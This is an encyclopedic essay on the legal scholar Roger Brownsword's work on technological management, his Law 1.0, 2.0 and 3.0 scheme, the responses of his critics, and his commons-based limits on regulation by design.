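# Roger Brownsword on technological management and the regulation of AI

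## Brownsword's career and his three kinds of legal thinking

Roger Brownsword is a legal scholar at King's College London and Bournemouth University who studies how new technologies affect law. He argues that regulators are coming to rely less on rules. A rule sets out what people ought to do, but they can still break it. Regulators can instead design a product, a place or a piece of software so that nobody can do the unwanted thing. Brownsword calls this technological management, and for about twenty years he has asked when a community should accept it.

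Brownsword came to the subject fairly late. He took up his first academic post in 1968, according to King's College London's *Professor Roger Brownsword*. For years he wrote about contract law, often with J. N. Adams, and the two traced the rival ideologies behind judges' decisions. In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) says that if he had lectured on law's failings in the 1980s, he would have left out breakthrough technologies.

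His other early interest was legal philosophy. With Deryck Beyleveld he wrote *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986), which defends the natural-law view that to call a rule law is partly to make a moral claim for it. Bournemouth University's *Professor Roger Brownsword* traces the same approach through two later books by the pair, on human dignity in bioethics (2001) and on consent (2007). His interest in bioethics led to work on technology. In 1998 he and Beyleveld published on human genetics and human rights, and a year later he and Geraint Howells examined how contract law should treat people who shop on the internet. He also sat on bodies that gave practical advice on such matters, including the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the ethics council of UK Biobank, which he chaired from 2011 to 2015.

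Law and technology was barely a field when Brownsword entered it, and he did much to establish it. In 2007 he became the founding director of the Centre for Technology, Ethics, Law and Society (TELOS) at King's College London. The next year he and Karen Yeung, who later ran the centre, edited *Regulating Technologies*, and in 2009 he and Han Somsen of Tilburg University launched the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. He published a textbook with Morag Goodwin in 2012 and edited the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2017) with Yeung and Eloise Scotford. In *On Technological Innovation, Inequality, Regulations and Governance*, he told Peruzzo, Vilaça and colleagues (2025) that his technology books were being translated into Chinese, but that "no one wants to read" his contract books in China.

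### Keeping rules in touch with technology

The idea of regulatory connection runs through Brownsword's earlier work on technology. In *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution* (2008), he discusses connection as one of four problems facing anyone who tries to control fast technological change, along with effectiveness, legitimacy and compliance. Connection means keeping rules suited to what they govern over time. Legislators write rules with certain devices and habits in mind. When either changes, the rules may become unclear, or cover too much or too little, and regulators then have to make them fit again.

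Manwaring's *Kickstarting Reconnection* (2017) uses the theft of a driverless car to show that the law can lose contact with a technology on some questions and not others. Stealing the car is an ordinary offence, and its software makes no difference. If the thief then crashes it, the law is much less certain, and the thief, the owner, the manufacturer or the developer of the faulty software that let the thief in might each be liable. Manwaring also gives examples of successful reconnection. Legislators in New South Wales created a claim for wrongful death in 1846, in response to railways and other industrial machinery, and in 2006 an Australian federal judge accepted that a click on a website button made a signed, written contract.

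In *Regulatory connection I*, a chapter of their textbook, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) think it is easy to overstate the complaint that a new technology has arrived in a legal void. General doctrines such as product liability and informed consent already give some protection to anyone a new device or procedure might injure. The wider regulatory environment is everything that steers conduct in a setting, from statutes and social norms to the design of buildings. It may also carry a default signal, such as "do not proceed without clear authorisation".

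Keeping the law connected to a changing technology is harder than connecting it in the first place. A House of Lords committee proposed that the Food Standards Agency review the law on nanotechnology in food every three years, and Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, ask whether regulators can do better. Legislators can draft in technology-neutral terms, delegate powers to a minister, or encourage judges to read statutes by their purpose. Where an industry regulates itself, the state can strengthen the arrangement by becoming a partner in it. None of these methods is sure to work, and the more easily a rule can adapt to the technology, the less certain people can be in advance about how it applies to them.

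### Two waves of disruption

Those repairs all change rules. Brownsword's later work adds a more unsettling possibility, which he often introduces with an incident at London Gatwick. Shortly before Christmas 2018, the airport closed for two days after an unauthorised drone was sighted nearby. Some people called for better rules, and the government promised the police new powers and widened the no-fly zone around airports to three miles. Others wanted a device that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport, or would at least bring one down. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) treats the two reactions as examples of two waves in which technology has disrupted law.

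The first wave began with industrialisation, which showed that existing rules were unfit for their purpose. Criminal law had required a guilty mind. But from the middle of the nineteenth century, courts in England and the United States began to convict sellers of adulterated food and polluters of waterways without proof of intent or negligence, because prosecutors did not have time to prove either in every case. Tort law, the law of compensation for injury, had rested on fault, which suited a small farming society. Factories and railways exposed strangers to new dangers, so lawmakers moved towards stricter liability, but they also granted immunities to protect young industries.

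Contract law changed in a similar way. Judges had looked for a real meeting of minds, but a railway company could hardly check that each passenger had read and accepted its terms. In *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), the test became whether the company had given reasonable notice of the terms, which is the "objective" approach to agreement. Other technologies raised questions that no existing rule covered. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, the British government set up a committee of inquiry, and in 1990 Parliament passed a statute specifically to regulate such treatment.

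In the second wave, the doubt is about whether to use rules at all. Regulators who already think in terms of managing risk notice that cameras, software and product design can manage it too. At the soft end of Brownsword's spectrum, these tools support a rule. A surveillance camera makes speeding more likely to be detected, but the driver can still speed. At the hard end, they remove the option, and he includes here a 2019 European proposal to fit all new cars with devices that keep them within the speed limit. He grants that people have regulated by design ever since they put locks on their doors, but he thinks the range and sophistication of the tools are new, as is the prospect of automating people out of the process. In an article reprinted in *Law in a Technological Context* (Brownsword, 2026), he describes three waves instead of two and discusses the authority of law and respect for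 it.

### Law 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

According to Brownsword, each wave also changed how lawyers think. In 2019 he called the resulting mind-sets coherentist, regulatory-instrumentalist and technocratic. *Law 3.0* (Brownsword, 2020) gives them the version numbers by which most readers now know them. He took the numbering from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which sorts forms of life by how far they can redesign themselves. Döker (2025), in *Roger Brownsword (2024) The Future of Governance*, notes that this is only an analogy, based on the shared idea of an evolutionary transition.

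Law 1.0, or coherentism, is the way judges and litigators think. Brownsword defines it by four features. Coherentists value the internal consistency of doctrine for its own sake, do not ask whether the law serves a regulatory purpose, try hard to fit new things into existing categories, and reason from general principles. Faced with e-mail, a coherentist asks whether it counts as an instantaneous communication, like a telephone call, because the rules on when a contract is formed already depend on that distinction.

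Law 2.0, or regulatory-instrumentalism, is the thinking of legislators and policy-makers. They care little for doctrinal consistency, judge law by whether it achieves chosen policies, and are willing to write a new statute for a new problem. They also think about risk. If a measure fails, they try another, whereas a coherentist would be content to correct the individual wrong.

Law 3.0, or technocratic thinking, starts from the same purposes but adds technical solutions to the available means, either to support the rules or to replace them. Law 1.0 thinking takes place in courts and Law 2.0 in legislatures, but Law 3.0 is harder to place because police forces, banks and technology companies all adopt technical controls without prior public debate. Brownsword and Somsen, in *Law, Innovation and Technology* (2021), therefore describe the Law 3.0 conversation as "everywhere and yet, publicly,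 transparently, and officially, nowhere". They would prefer it to begin in government and the legislature, which would set ground rules for everyone else.

The three ways of thinking coexist, unlike numbered software releases, where each version replaces the last. Brownsword and Somsen use "Law 3.0" with a capital letter for the whole landscape and "law 3.0" for the technocratic conversation alone. The second and third ways of thinking are also not sharply separated. Brownsword says that technocratic thinking is arguably just an offshoot of regulatory-instrumentalism so long as the tools only assist rules, and that it becomes a new paradigm once they prevent the act outright. A speed camera and a speed limiter therefore both belong to Law 3.0, but only the limiter, which prevents speeding, departs from regulatory-instrumentalism.

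Brownsword illustrates the scheme with a case from the writer John Frank Weaver, who imagined a robot babysitter at a shopping mall in Japan. The robot is watching a child responsibly, but the child runs out of the care area and trips an elderly woman. Should the parents be liable?

A coherentist takes the question as it stands and applies the principles of fault, causation and the duty to put right a wrong. Whether the parents pay depends on what the community thinks fair, just and reasonable, and communities may well differ. A regulatory-instrumentalist would have wanted a compensation scheme agreed before the mall was licensed to offer robot childcare and before parents could use it. The parents would then owe whatever the scheme laid down. A technocrat tries to make the accident impossible. Brownsword suggests an invisible fence at the edge of the care zone, like those that stop supermarket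 trolleys from leaving the car park, so that children and shoppers cannot collide.

The third answer largely removes Weaver's question about liability. This makes technocratic thinking attractive, but it is also a reason for unease, because the fence works by restraining the child, an issue that doesn't arise under the other two approaches. Those approaches are still needed because fences fail, and if this one did, the woman would need somebody to compensate her.

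Brownsword does not think a community can choose one way of thinking and stick to it. He thinks coherentism suits stable times but is inadequate for dealing with drones and robot carers. He treats regulatory-instrumentalism as a plausible default and thinks a technical solution is always worth considering. But he worries that people who think only about what works will "flatten" every conflict into a balance of interests, treating human rights and human dignity as just more interests to weigh. Technological management makes him worry about this more, so he looks for limits that come before any such balancing.

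### The law of the horse

Brownsword often argues against Frank Easterbrook, an American federal appeals judge. At an early conference on the law of cyberspace, in the 1990s, Easterbrook told the audience that their subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". People sell horses, race them and get kicked by them, but a student who collected all those cases would miss the principles they share with the rest of the law. Easterbrook thought it better to study property, torts and commercial transactions, and to apply the general rules to horses or computers.

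Brownsword points out that this failed as a forecast. Courses, textbooks and research centres on internet law multiplied, and legislators, above all in Europe, wrote dedicated statutes where Easterbrook had expected general principles to be enough. Brownsword nonetheless concedes that most of Easterbrook's paper is a plea for clear rules and well-defined property rights. He also thinks it "not so clear" that Easterbrook was wrong about teaching, since students do need to learn how new facts fit old principles, and lawyers still argue in this way about whether a smart contract (an agreement that software carries out automatically) is a contract at all. But he still thinks Easterbrook was in denial, because someone who teaches only the general rules hides from students that technology has been upsetting those rules since the nineteenth century and may now displace some of them.

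The charge is fair, though Brownsword's own earlier work gives Easterbrook some support. When he and Goodwin warned against exaggerating the legal void around new technologies, they were relying on general doctrines to cover things that nobody had in mind when judges developed them. Bespoke statutes show that general principles were not enough, but those principles could still have been working. If anything, Brownsword has since hardened his position. By Döker's account, *The Future of Governance* (2024) presents Easterbrook as a textbook case of Law 1.0, a judge who underestimated technological change and overestimated how far old principles could extend.

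### What reviewers made of the scheme

Two reviewers of *Law 3.0* liked the book on the whole. Downey (2021), in *Roger Brownsword (2020) Law 3.0*, considers the layered treatment of Gatwick and the robot babysitter one of the book's main strengths, and agrees that lawyers have defaulted to Law 1.0 for too long. Tomíšek (2023), in *Brownsword, R.: Law 3.0*, a review in Czech, finds the book concise and readable, and thinks the spread of generative AI makes its subject more pressing.

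Downey and Tomíšek both doubt that the scheme is new. Downey points to the concrete barriers between opposing lanes of traffic, a twentieth-century measure that prevents head-on collisions without requiring anything of drivers. Tomíšek finds little new in the first half of the book, since regulators have long used economic instruments and other means besides rules. Downey admits that the objection may be semantic, and Brownsword already concedes its substance in his remark about door locks. This leaves a narrower claim, which Tomíšek accepts, that design has become common and powerful enough for lawyers to examine it as closely as they examine rules.

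Another criticism is that Law 3.0 is itself a box, just as confining as the doctrinal thinking Brownsword wants lawyers to move beyond. Döker reports Brownsword's reply that any account needs some conceptual structure, and that his complaint is that the Law 1.0 box is no longer adequate. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the scheme a tool to be kept only as long as it is useful. Döker also observes that *The Future of Governance*, as an introduction, covers many key concepts without examining them in depth.

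Tomíšek finds the proposal for a special international body to regulate technology ambitious almost to the point of naivety, and he suspects a Euro-Atlantic slant in Brownsword's account of the basic conditions of human life. He also regrets that the book barely discusses digital rights management, the technical locks publishers put on films, music and e-books, because he considers it a good example of a technological measure whose legitimacy is in doubt.

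## Technological management: what it is and whether it replaces law

Brownsword built the idea of technological management on a claim by Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does. A law against trespass leaves each person to decide whether to trespass, but a password system keeps out anyone without the password, whatever they decide. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) quotes Lessig's remark that people obey code "because one can do nothing else". A well-designed system therefore leaves no room for civil disobedience.

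Lessig contrasted the "East Coast" code that legislators write in Washington with the "West Coast" code that programmers write in Silicon Valley. In *Code, control, and choice*, Brownsword (2005) turned this contrast into two model communities. Regulators on his East Coast work roughly as they do in modern states. They declare a position, press people to comply and act against those who don't, with some help from markets and social pressure. His West Coast is a thought experiment in which regulators rely on design alone. They build the conduct they want into the system, check that it occurs, and repair the system if it doesn't.

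Brownsword favoured the West Coast in the comparison by assuming that its regulators always meant well, and even that they would build in whatever moral code the person choosing between the two communities preferred. He still could not bring himself to choose the West Coast. A year later he wondered whether he had failed to believe his own assumption, but he remained reluctant when he tried his best to believe it. Lee Tien, writing in the United States about information technology, had independently expressed very similar doubts in 2004.

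In the 2006 paper, Brownsword looks for a compromise, using Alex, the teenage thug of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, as the hard case. One option is to use technology only to detect crimes and identify offenders, so that Alex could still offend but would be caught. This would leave his victims exposed to the worst crimes, which no punishment can repair. Another is to use technology to make only the gravest harms impossible, keep surveillance from becoming too intrusive, and treat offenders only with their informed consent. Brownsword reaches no firm conclusion here either.

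In a footnote to the 2005 paper, Brownsword suggested keeping "regulation" for measures that engage people's practical reason, meaning their own reasoning about what to do, and using "code" for measures that bypass it. He also counted only governmental bodies as regulators. He later dropped both restrictions. By 2015 he used "regulation" for any instrument, legal or non-legal, governmental or non-governmental, that somebody designs to channel a group's behaviour. On this definition, a supermarket that fits its trolleys with locking wheels is regulating its customers.

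### From a rule to a design

Technological management can rule out an unwanted act. Brownsword wrote in 2019 that it can also take people out of the activity altogether, whether they are likely to break a rule or to be harmed when someone else does.

He sets out the process in five steps, illustrated here with one of his stock examples, the golf cart. A regulator begins with a view about what people should do. The managers of a golf club think players should keep their carts on the path. They could express this view as a rule and penalise anyone who broke it. Instead they use a technology, such as a satellite positioning system that stops carts from leaving the path, or get somebody else to use one. They intend this to produce the conduct the rule would have required. As a result, the player learns only where the cart can and cannot go, and may never hear what the managers think about driving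 on the grass.

The regulator's intention is essential. A stream across the course also stops carts, but nobody put it there in place of a rule. Brownsword also has in mind designs that remove options people would otherwise have. He accepts that technology can add options, as aircraft did, and that people may gain new ones in exchange for those they lose. He calls the five steps highly schematic. In practice, regulators differ in how openly they proceed and how much debate they allow, first about the underlying view and then about using technology to impose it.

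*Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) draws on Brownsword's later work to distinguish technological management from two other uses of technology, in which people govern by rules with technical help or machines apply rules automatically. In a shop, for example, cameras and an exit alarm help staff enforce the rule against theft, but a thief can still run. If software identified the thief and imposed a fine without any human decision, a machine would be applying the rule, but the theft would still have happened. Brownsword speaks of full technological management only when shoppers cannot leave with goods they have not paid for.

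### Soft and hard measures

Many measures fall between helping to enforce a rule and replacing it. Brownsword borrows a scale from Pat O'Malley, who applied it to speeding cars. At the soft end, a device warns drivers that they are over the limit. If they ignore the warning, a stricter version reports them to a central registry, including how fast and how far they sped. At the hard end, the system disables the car or holds it to the limit by controlling the brakes or accelerator. O'Malley describes this last step as a leap from perfect detection to perfect prevention.

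The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt draws a similar line using a house that manages its own electricity. She calls a display that shows the occupants their usage "regulative" because they can ignore it. A system that blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day is "constitutive", which Brownsword equates with full technological management. But Hildebrandt also counts the system as regulative if the occupants programmed it to do this themselves. The machine is blocked in both cases, so hardness must depend on who chose the setting as well as on what the device does.

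Brownsword's own map partly records this. It has two grids, and on the first he plots the kind of measure against the kind of regulator.

| | Public regulator | Private regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | A statutory speed limit | A website's terms of access |
| **Technology** | A speed limiter that the state requires in every car | Trolleys that lock at the edge of a supermarket car park |

The second grid covers technologies only. Here he plots soft and hard measures against their location, which may be outside the person or inside.

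| | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | A warning on the dashboard | An implant that alerts its wearer |
| **Hard** | A car that will not start until people fasten their seat belts | Genetic engineering that removes a disposition to violence |

Brownsword offers both grids tentatively. The internal column is largely speculative, although he thinks wearable devices already make the boundary between internal and external harder to draw. The line between public and private is also uncertain, since governments enlist internet companies to act for them, or set targets and let firms decide how to meet them. But the grids do draw attention to who exercises power and how. Brownsword quotes Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, who observes that the technologies that govern people have no body of theory comparable to the centuries of legal and political theory.

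For the same reason, Brownsword (2019), in *Law, Technology and Society*, treats legal rules as one part of a larger regulatory environment. An airport has rules about parking, smoking and unattended bags, but its building also makes anyone who wants to catch a plane follow a single track from check-in to boarding, through a zone full of identification and surveillance equipment. In 1985, Clifford Shearing and Phillip Stenning noticed something similar at Disney World, where the vehicles that carry visitors around also serve as barriers. Brownsword claims only that law and code belong to the same environment. This is a weaker claim than the slogan that "code is law", and it doesn't require him to argue that physical barriers are a kind of law.

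### What people hear from a regulator

According to Brownsword, regulators can address people in three registers. In the moral register, they tell people that an act is right or wrong. In the prudential register, they appeal to self-interest, usually by threatening a penalty. In the register of practicability, they convey only that something can or cannot be done. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) uses "complexion" for the character these signals give a regulatory environment. Brownsword wants lawyers to watch for a shift from "ought" to "can".

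That shift can begin well before anything becomes impossible. A driver who slows down near a school may be thinking of the children or of the fine. In the 2006 paper, Brownsword argued that if detection became almost certain, the fine would become the dominant reason, and most people would do the right thing for the wrong reason. He recalled Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which made its wearer invisible. With no risk of being caught, only a moral reason could hold the wearer back. A driver facing a perfect camera can still slow down for the children's sake, but a speed limiter caps the car's speed whether the driver is thinking of the children or the fine.

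Brownsword explains the loss through an example from H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined an outsider who watches traffic and notices only that cars tend to stop when a light turns red. The outsider misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. In the abstract of a 2014 University of Bristol lecture, *In the Year 2061*, Brownsword predicts that by 2061 the outsider will no longer be missing anything, because a suite of technologies will control the traffic and drivers will have no attitude to the rules of the road.

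When people hear only what is practicable, they don't learn the regulator's reasons, so they lose the chance to obey out of conviction or disobey in protest. They may not even know what problem the design is meant to solve. In 2006 Brownsword added that citizens on the West Coast lose their say in making the rules, but this seems to be a feature of his model more than of the technology, since a legislature can debate a speed limiter as openly as a speed limit. People can also approve of a requirement that they are unable to break, but their conduct no longer depends on whether they approve. Brownsword worries about this mainly because of what it may do to a moral community.

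### The seat-belt interlock

The American debate about seat belts in the 1970s shows that a hard measure can fail even when officials expect it to save many lives. Brownsword takes the story from Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). An "interlock" would have immobilised a car unless its occupants were wearing their belts. The US Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries.

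In terms of the five steps, officials thought people should wear belts and could have supported a rule requiring it, but the interlock would have secured the result without leaving motorists a choice. Its supporters compared it to vaccines and to the guards on factory machines. The comparison helped little because opponents disliked the way each accepted safety measure became an argument for another. They also objected to technology as "big brother". Congress rejected the interlock in 1974. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that legislators saw the car as a private space, unlike a workplace or a public conveyance, and that safety "did not always trump liberty".

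The case counts against assuming that regulators will get whatever technology works best. It is less useful as a guide to designs that people hardly notice, since a car that would not start was impossible to miss. A technology may also avoid such resistance by making the human being unnecessary. Brownsword considers a device that would disable mobile phones in moving cars, which many drivers would presumably resent. But if cars drive themselves, the people inside can make calls safely, so the rule against phoning at the wheel becomes redundant and the argument about drivers' liberty no longer needs to be settled.

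In *Technology As Regulation*, Brownsword expects support for technological tools to come from discontent with rules and the fallible people who apply them. He expects resistance where the tools violate values such as dignity or privacy, where people do not trust the tools or those promoting them, and where the tools no longer seem "human-centric".

### Will law die, or only change?

Brownsword chose 2061 for his best-known prediction because it will be the centenary of Hart's book. He makes the modest prediction that, by then, technological management will exist alongside legal, moral and social norms as "a significant regulatory instrument". He expects some regulators to use it to control crime, and others to use it for health and safety or to protect the environment. The University of Bristol abstract from the year before makes the bolder claim that the domain of law "will have shrunk"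 as technology replaces rules.

These two versions are compatible, since law could survive with a smaller domain, but they differ greatly in how likely they are to be wrong. Going by Brownsword's own examples of airports and hotel key cards, technological management already existed beside legal rules when he made the prediction. A smaller domain for law would be much more striking, but he doesn't say how to measure it. Legislators could keep passing more statutes every year even as designers took over work that rules used to do.

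William Lucy, a legal theorist at Durham University, goes much further. In *The Death of Law* (2022), he predicts that law will die before 2061 and that Hart's picture of it will be useless at least two decades earlier. He uses "law" to mean "law's abstract judgment", the modern practice of treating people as having the same basic capacities and rights, holding them to the same general standards, and accepting only a few excuses. For example, a driver who causes a crash cannot escape liability for negligence by pleading a divorce, flu and a bad night's sleep. In feudal England, by contrast, people's legal rights depended on their rank. Lucy thinks abstract judgment is so closely tied to government by rules that it will not survive the move to technological management.

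He gives two reasons for expecting that move. One is that politicians, insurers and many lawyers have come to see litigation as a disease. In the US federal courts, 15.2 per cent of civil cases went to trial in 1940 but only 1.8 per cent in 2002. In Ontario, civil trials fell from about 5,000 a year in the mid-1970s to just over 1,000 in 2003. English courts have pressed litigants to try mediation, and governments there have cut legal aid. The complete cure would be to make disputes impossible, with contracts that nobody can breach and cars that nobody can drive negligently.

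Lucy's other reason comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that modern power is less about punishing disobedience than about managing the health, wealth and habits of whole populations. This kind of power needs constant monitoring and correction, which technological management provides very well. Foucault also held that power works through people who are free to act otherwise, but Lucy replies that this was true only while those in power had no alternative.

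The trial figures are weak evidence for the death of law. Lucy himself attributes part of the decline to new court procedures and to judges who encourage settlement, and he notes that these countries have never had more statutes or more lawyers. People who settle a claim usually consider what a court would decide, so the rules still affect the outcome. Much of the decline also came before the technologies that are supposed to end law. The argument from Foucault is better, because it explains why so many different regulators find technological management attractive. But Lucy concludes from it that smart regulators "must surely be technological managers", and the interlock shows that a legislature can reject a measure despite its expected benefits.

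*Law School 2061*, Lucy's review of two of Brownsword's books, also imagines a less uniform future. Some countries have adopted technological management wholeheartedly, others combine it with traditional law, and "throwback" countries have rejected it and simplified their legal codes. Judges in the throwback countries decide liability for self-driving vehicles by starting from the old law on animals. The scenario is satire as much as forecasting, but it is closer to Brownsword's prediction than to Lucy's own obituary for law.

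Ződi and Bódig take the opposite view from Lucy and think that he and Brownsword both exaggerate how new technological management is. Their main argument is that it moves rules from the many people who use a product to the few who make or control it. When a golf cart cannot leave the path, the player no longer has a rule to follow, but somebody has to set up the cart, and the law can impose duties on that person. They therefore consider it misleading to call technological management "non-normative", as Brownsword does, since any system of regulation contains norms for someone.

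Ződi and Bódig also argue that Brownsword and Lucy compare technological management with only one part of law, which includes subjects such as contract, tort and crime. Modern states also issue huge numbers of detailed instructions. A general duty not to injure people through carelessness lets a building's owner decide what to do, while a duty to install a fire alarm of a certain specification does not. Governments have made detailed rules like this since the nineteenth century, and greatly increased their number in the 1960s and 1970s. Many of these rules can be turned into checklists and then into software, so technological management seems to Ződi and Bódig to be the next stage of a familiar development.

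Ződi and Bódig's first argument corrects Brownsword's terminology but leaves his schema intact. The schema describes what the regulatee encounters, and the player still encounters no "ought", however many duties the manufacturer has. They also acknowledge that Brownsword had noticed the shift towards designers. Their comparison with detailed rules explains well where technological management came from, but it does not remove the difference at the hard end of the scale, since an owner can still break the law by failing to install the fire alarm.

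Ződi and Bódig are more persuasive about why technological management spreads. They think Brownsword says too little about institutions, and point to governments that lack the money and expertise to enforce all their rules, and to online platforms, where control by software is the default. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to run a complaints procedure and give reasons for their decisions, but lets them decide much of what users may say. Law and technological management coexist here, as Brownsword predicted, although private companies hold much of the power. Ződi and Bódig call the death of law "premature at best", but they do not think public authorities are certain to keep control of the balance between law and technological management.

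## The limits he sets: the commons, moral agency and the Rule of Law

If law and technological management are to coexist, someone must decide where design should stop. Brownsword thinks regulators have little to guide them. He complains in his 2019 article on the disruption of law that they treat every principle as open to reasonable dispute and have no settled order of importance for the things they balance. He wants to give regulators a foundation for their decisions and a ranking of competing considerations.

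Brownsword ranks regulators' responsibilities in three tiers, and a higher tier always takes priority over a lower one. Regulators must first protect the commons, meaning the conditions that any human community needs to exist and act. He calls this duty stewardship. Next, they must respect the fundamental values that give their own community its identity. Last, they must look for an acceptable balance between legitimate interests. The duty to the commons binds every regulator, public or private, in every country, while the content of the other two duties depends on what each community recognises.

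Much everyday regulation belongs to the third tier. Brownsword's example is the regulation of illegal material online. Strict liability for whatever users post might stop platforms from expanding useful services, but complete immunity would suit terrorists and copyright pirates. Most legal systems give platforms immunity until they have notice of the material, and many people want to revisit that compromise now that the leading platforms are rich corporations. Regulators can make and revise such compromises as circumstances change, provided they do not trade away a fundamental value or part of the commons.

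On the second tier, communities that all profess respect for human dignity can still disagree about what it demands. Some see dignity as empowerment, supporting people's right to choose for themselves, while others see it as a constraint that forbids treating human life as a commodity or a mere instrument, even if everyone involved consents. They therefore disagree about embryo research, assisted dying and human enhancement. Utilitarians, who look to overall welfare, form the third corner of what Brownsword has called the bioethical triangle. A community might also regard government by rules and human officials as part of its identity. Some business communities, for example, reject self-enforcing contracts because guaranteed performance leaves no room for trust.

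### What belongs to the commons

In the 2019 version, the commons has three parts. The first is what people need to stay alive, including food, water, shelter, protection from disease and assault, and a planet that can support them. The second is the conditions for agency, which let people choose their own purposes, follow rules and form a sense of who they are. People need enough trust in others and enough predictability to make plans rather than only defend themselves. The third is the conditions for moral agency, which let people work out what is right and act on it. Brownsword doesn't say which moral theory they should hold, so utilitarians and libertarians can both belong to a moral community.

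In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* (2017), Brownsword imagines smart machines that enslave humanity and keep a few well-maintained specimens in a zoo. The machines would destroy human agency but not, on his definition, the conditions for human existence.

By 2025 Brownsword's list had changed to respect for planetary boundaries, peaceful co-existence, and a context that supports human agency. His earlier account already included planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which people risk catastrophic environmental change, under human existence. Peaceful co-existence is more prominent than in that account, where protection from assault was one of people's physical needs. Moral agency no longer has a separate entry. Brownsword describes agency as "purposive self-direction", which could include moral choice, but his case against making wrongdoing impossible was easier to state when moral agency had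 its own place on the top tier.

He now also calls these "foundational conditions", to distinguish them from fundamental values. A fundamental right binds a community because the community recognises it, but foundational conditions are supposed to bind everyone, including people who don't recognise them, which is a stronger claim and needs an argument.

### Why everyone should protect it

Brownsword's argument for the top tier comes down to three steps:

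1. Whatever people want to do, they need certain conditions in order to do it.
2. Each person must therefore value those conditions, whatever else they value.
3. Everyone must therefore protect those conditions for everyone.

The last step is the difficult one. Self-interest supports it fairly well for something like a stable climate, which nobody can enjoy alone, although a person may still hope that others will do the work of protecting it. But a dictator can keep freedom from violence or surveillance for himself and deny it to everybody else. Brownsword writes that agents who "reason impartially" will see that each person has a stake in the commons. The dictator could accept this and reply that he has no reason to be impartial.

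The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to close this gap in *Reason and Morality* (1978), and Beyleveld has defended the attempt for decades. Gewirth reasons from the point of view of someone who acts, and asks what that person must accept to avoid self-contradiction. Beyleveld and Brownsword set out the argument in three stages in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction* (2019).

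Gewirth's argument starts from the principle that anyone who wants an end must either take the necessary means or give up the end. Some conditions are necessary for any end, such as life, accurate information and enough mental equilibrium to attempt anything. Agents must therefore think they ought to defend these "generic conditions", unless they are willing to see their ability to act damaged. At the second stage, agents must claim a right to the conditions. They must hold that other people ought not to take them away against the agent's will, and ought to help, where possible, if the agent cannot secure them alone. At the third stage, they must grant the same right to all other agents, because the claim rests only on being an agent. Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. If he is right, the dictator contradicts himself as well as wronging his subjects.

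Sceptics often reject the second stage, arguing that I can need something, and resist anyone who tries to take it, without believing that they ought to leave it alone. A goalkeeper, for example, needs the striker to miss without thinking that the striker has a duty to miss. Other sceptics reject the third stage, or suspect that the whole argument belongs to a particular culture.

Beyleveld and Brownsword accept that this debate is unfinished and offer the sceptics a more modest argument. Anyone who already holds a moral view needs the generic conditions to act on it, so they may have to accept Gewirth's principle or abandon the view. They also point to writers who reach similar conclusions without relying on Gewirth. This may persuade people who already have moral commitments, but it does not address the dictator, who has none. The claim that the top tier binds everyone, regardless of what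 they recognise, therefore still depends on Gewirth's full argument.

Brownsword does not need the full argument in practice. He wrote in 2017 that it was not critical so long as regulators were working in a context of moral aspiration. He added that even someone who thinks humanity should end its own existence can put the case to regulators only while the commons is intact. That is true, but it shows only that such a person relies on the commons for now, not that they are wrong to want it to end.

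### When safety costs freedom

Ranking the tiers does not settle conflicts within the top one. Brownsword acknowledges this with geo-engineering, which a community might try if rules failed to keep it within the planetary boundaries. A failed attempt could make the environment worse, and even a technological intervention that protected human life could reduce the freedom that agency and virtue require.

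His case for precaution runs into the same difficulty. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Critics object that precaution ignores the benefits people give up. Brownsword replies that when the commons is at risk, it is rational to give up a benefit, because every benefit depends on the commons, provided that the benefit is not itself part of the commons. Freedom of action is part of the commons, so when a protective measure restricts freedom, precaution is a reason both for and against it.

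Brownsword tests the problem on John Doe, a man an algorithm identifies as dangerous. The algorithm makes fewer false accusations than police officers would, but it may still be wrong about Doe. Locking him up protects possible victims but takes away conditions he needs as an agent. Brownsword says regulators should minimize the total damage to the commons, and that existence should "prima facie" come before agency, but he leaves the question for further consideration. His own zoo example shows why this priority cannot be absolute, since it would then make a safe life in captivity preferable to a free life with slightly more danger.

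Beyleveld and Brownsword later gave people like Doe more definite protection. They would let the state restrict someone in advance only if the evidence showed beyond all reasonable doubt that the person would otherwise commit a crime that damages the generic conditions. The restriction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the person could demand an explanation and challenge it. They admit that predictive algorithms may not yet meet this standard. The standard is also hard to apply to a concrete barrier or a speed limiter, which restricts everyone, dangerous or not.

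### Doing right when wrong is impossible

Brownsword's most distinctive objection to technological management comes from the third part of the commons. He thinks human dignity, in its most basic sense, lies in freely doing the right thing for the right reason. If a design makes the wrong act impossible, people who do the right thing show nothing about themselves, because they had no alternative, and they may never learn why it is right. This sense of dignity comes before the dispute between empowerment and constraint, since both sides need people who can make moral judgements.

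He supports the point with a thought experiment by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She imagines that the laws of Aristotle's Athens worked so smoothly that citizens hardly noticed them. These Athenians almost never behave badly, but they "cannot begin to explain why they act in good ways". Brownsword concludes that they are not moral beings. The example is persuasive about moral learning, but less so about making wrongdoing impossible, because these Athenians are constrained by laws rather than physical barriers. They also don't understand their own conduct, whereas people who know why a bridge has barriers, and perhaps voted for them, do. The example therefore counts against hidden design more than against design that makes an act impossible.

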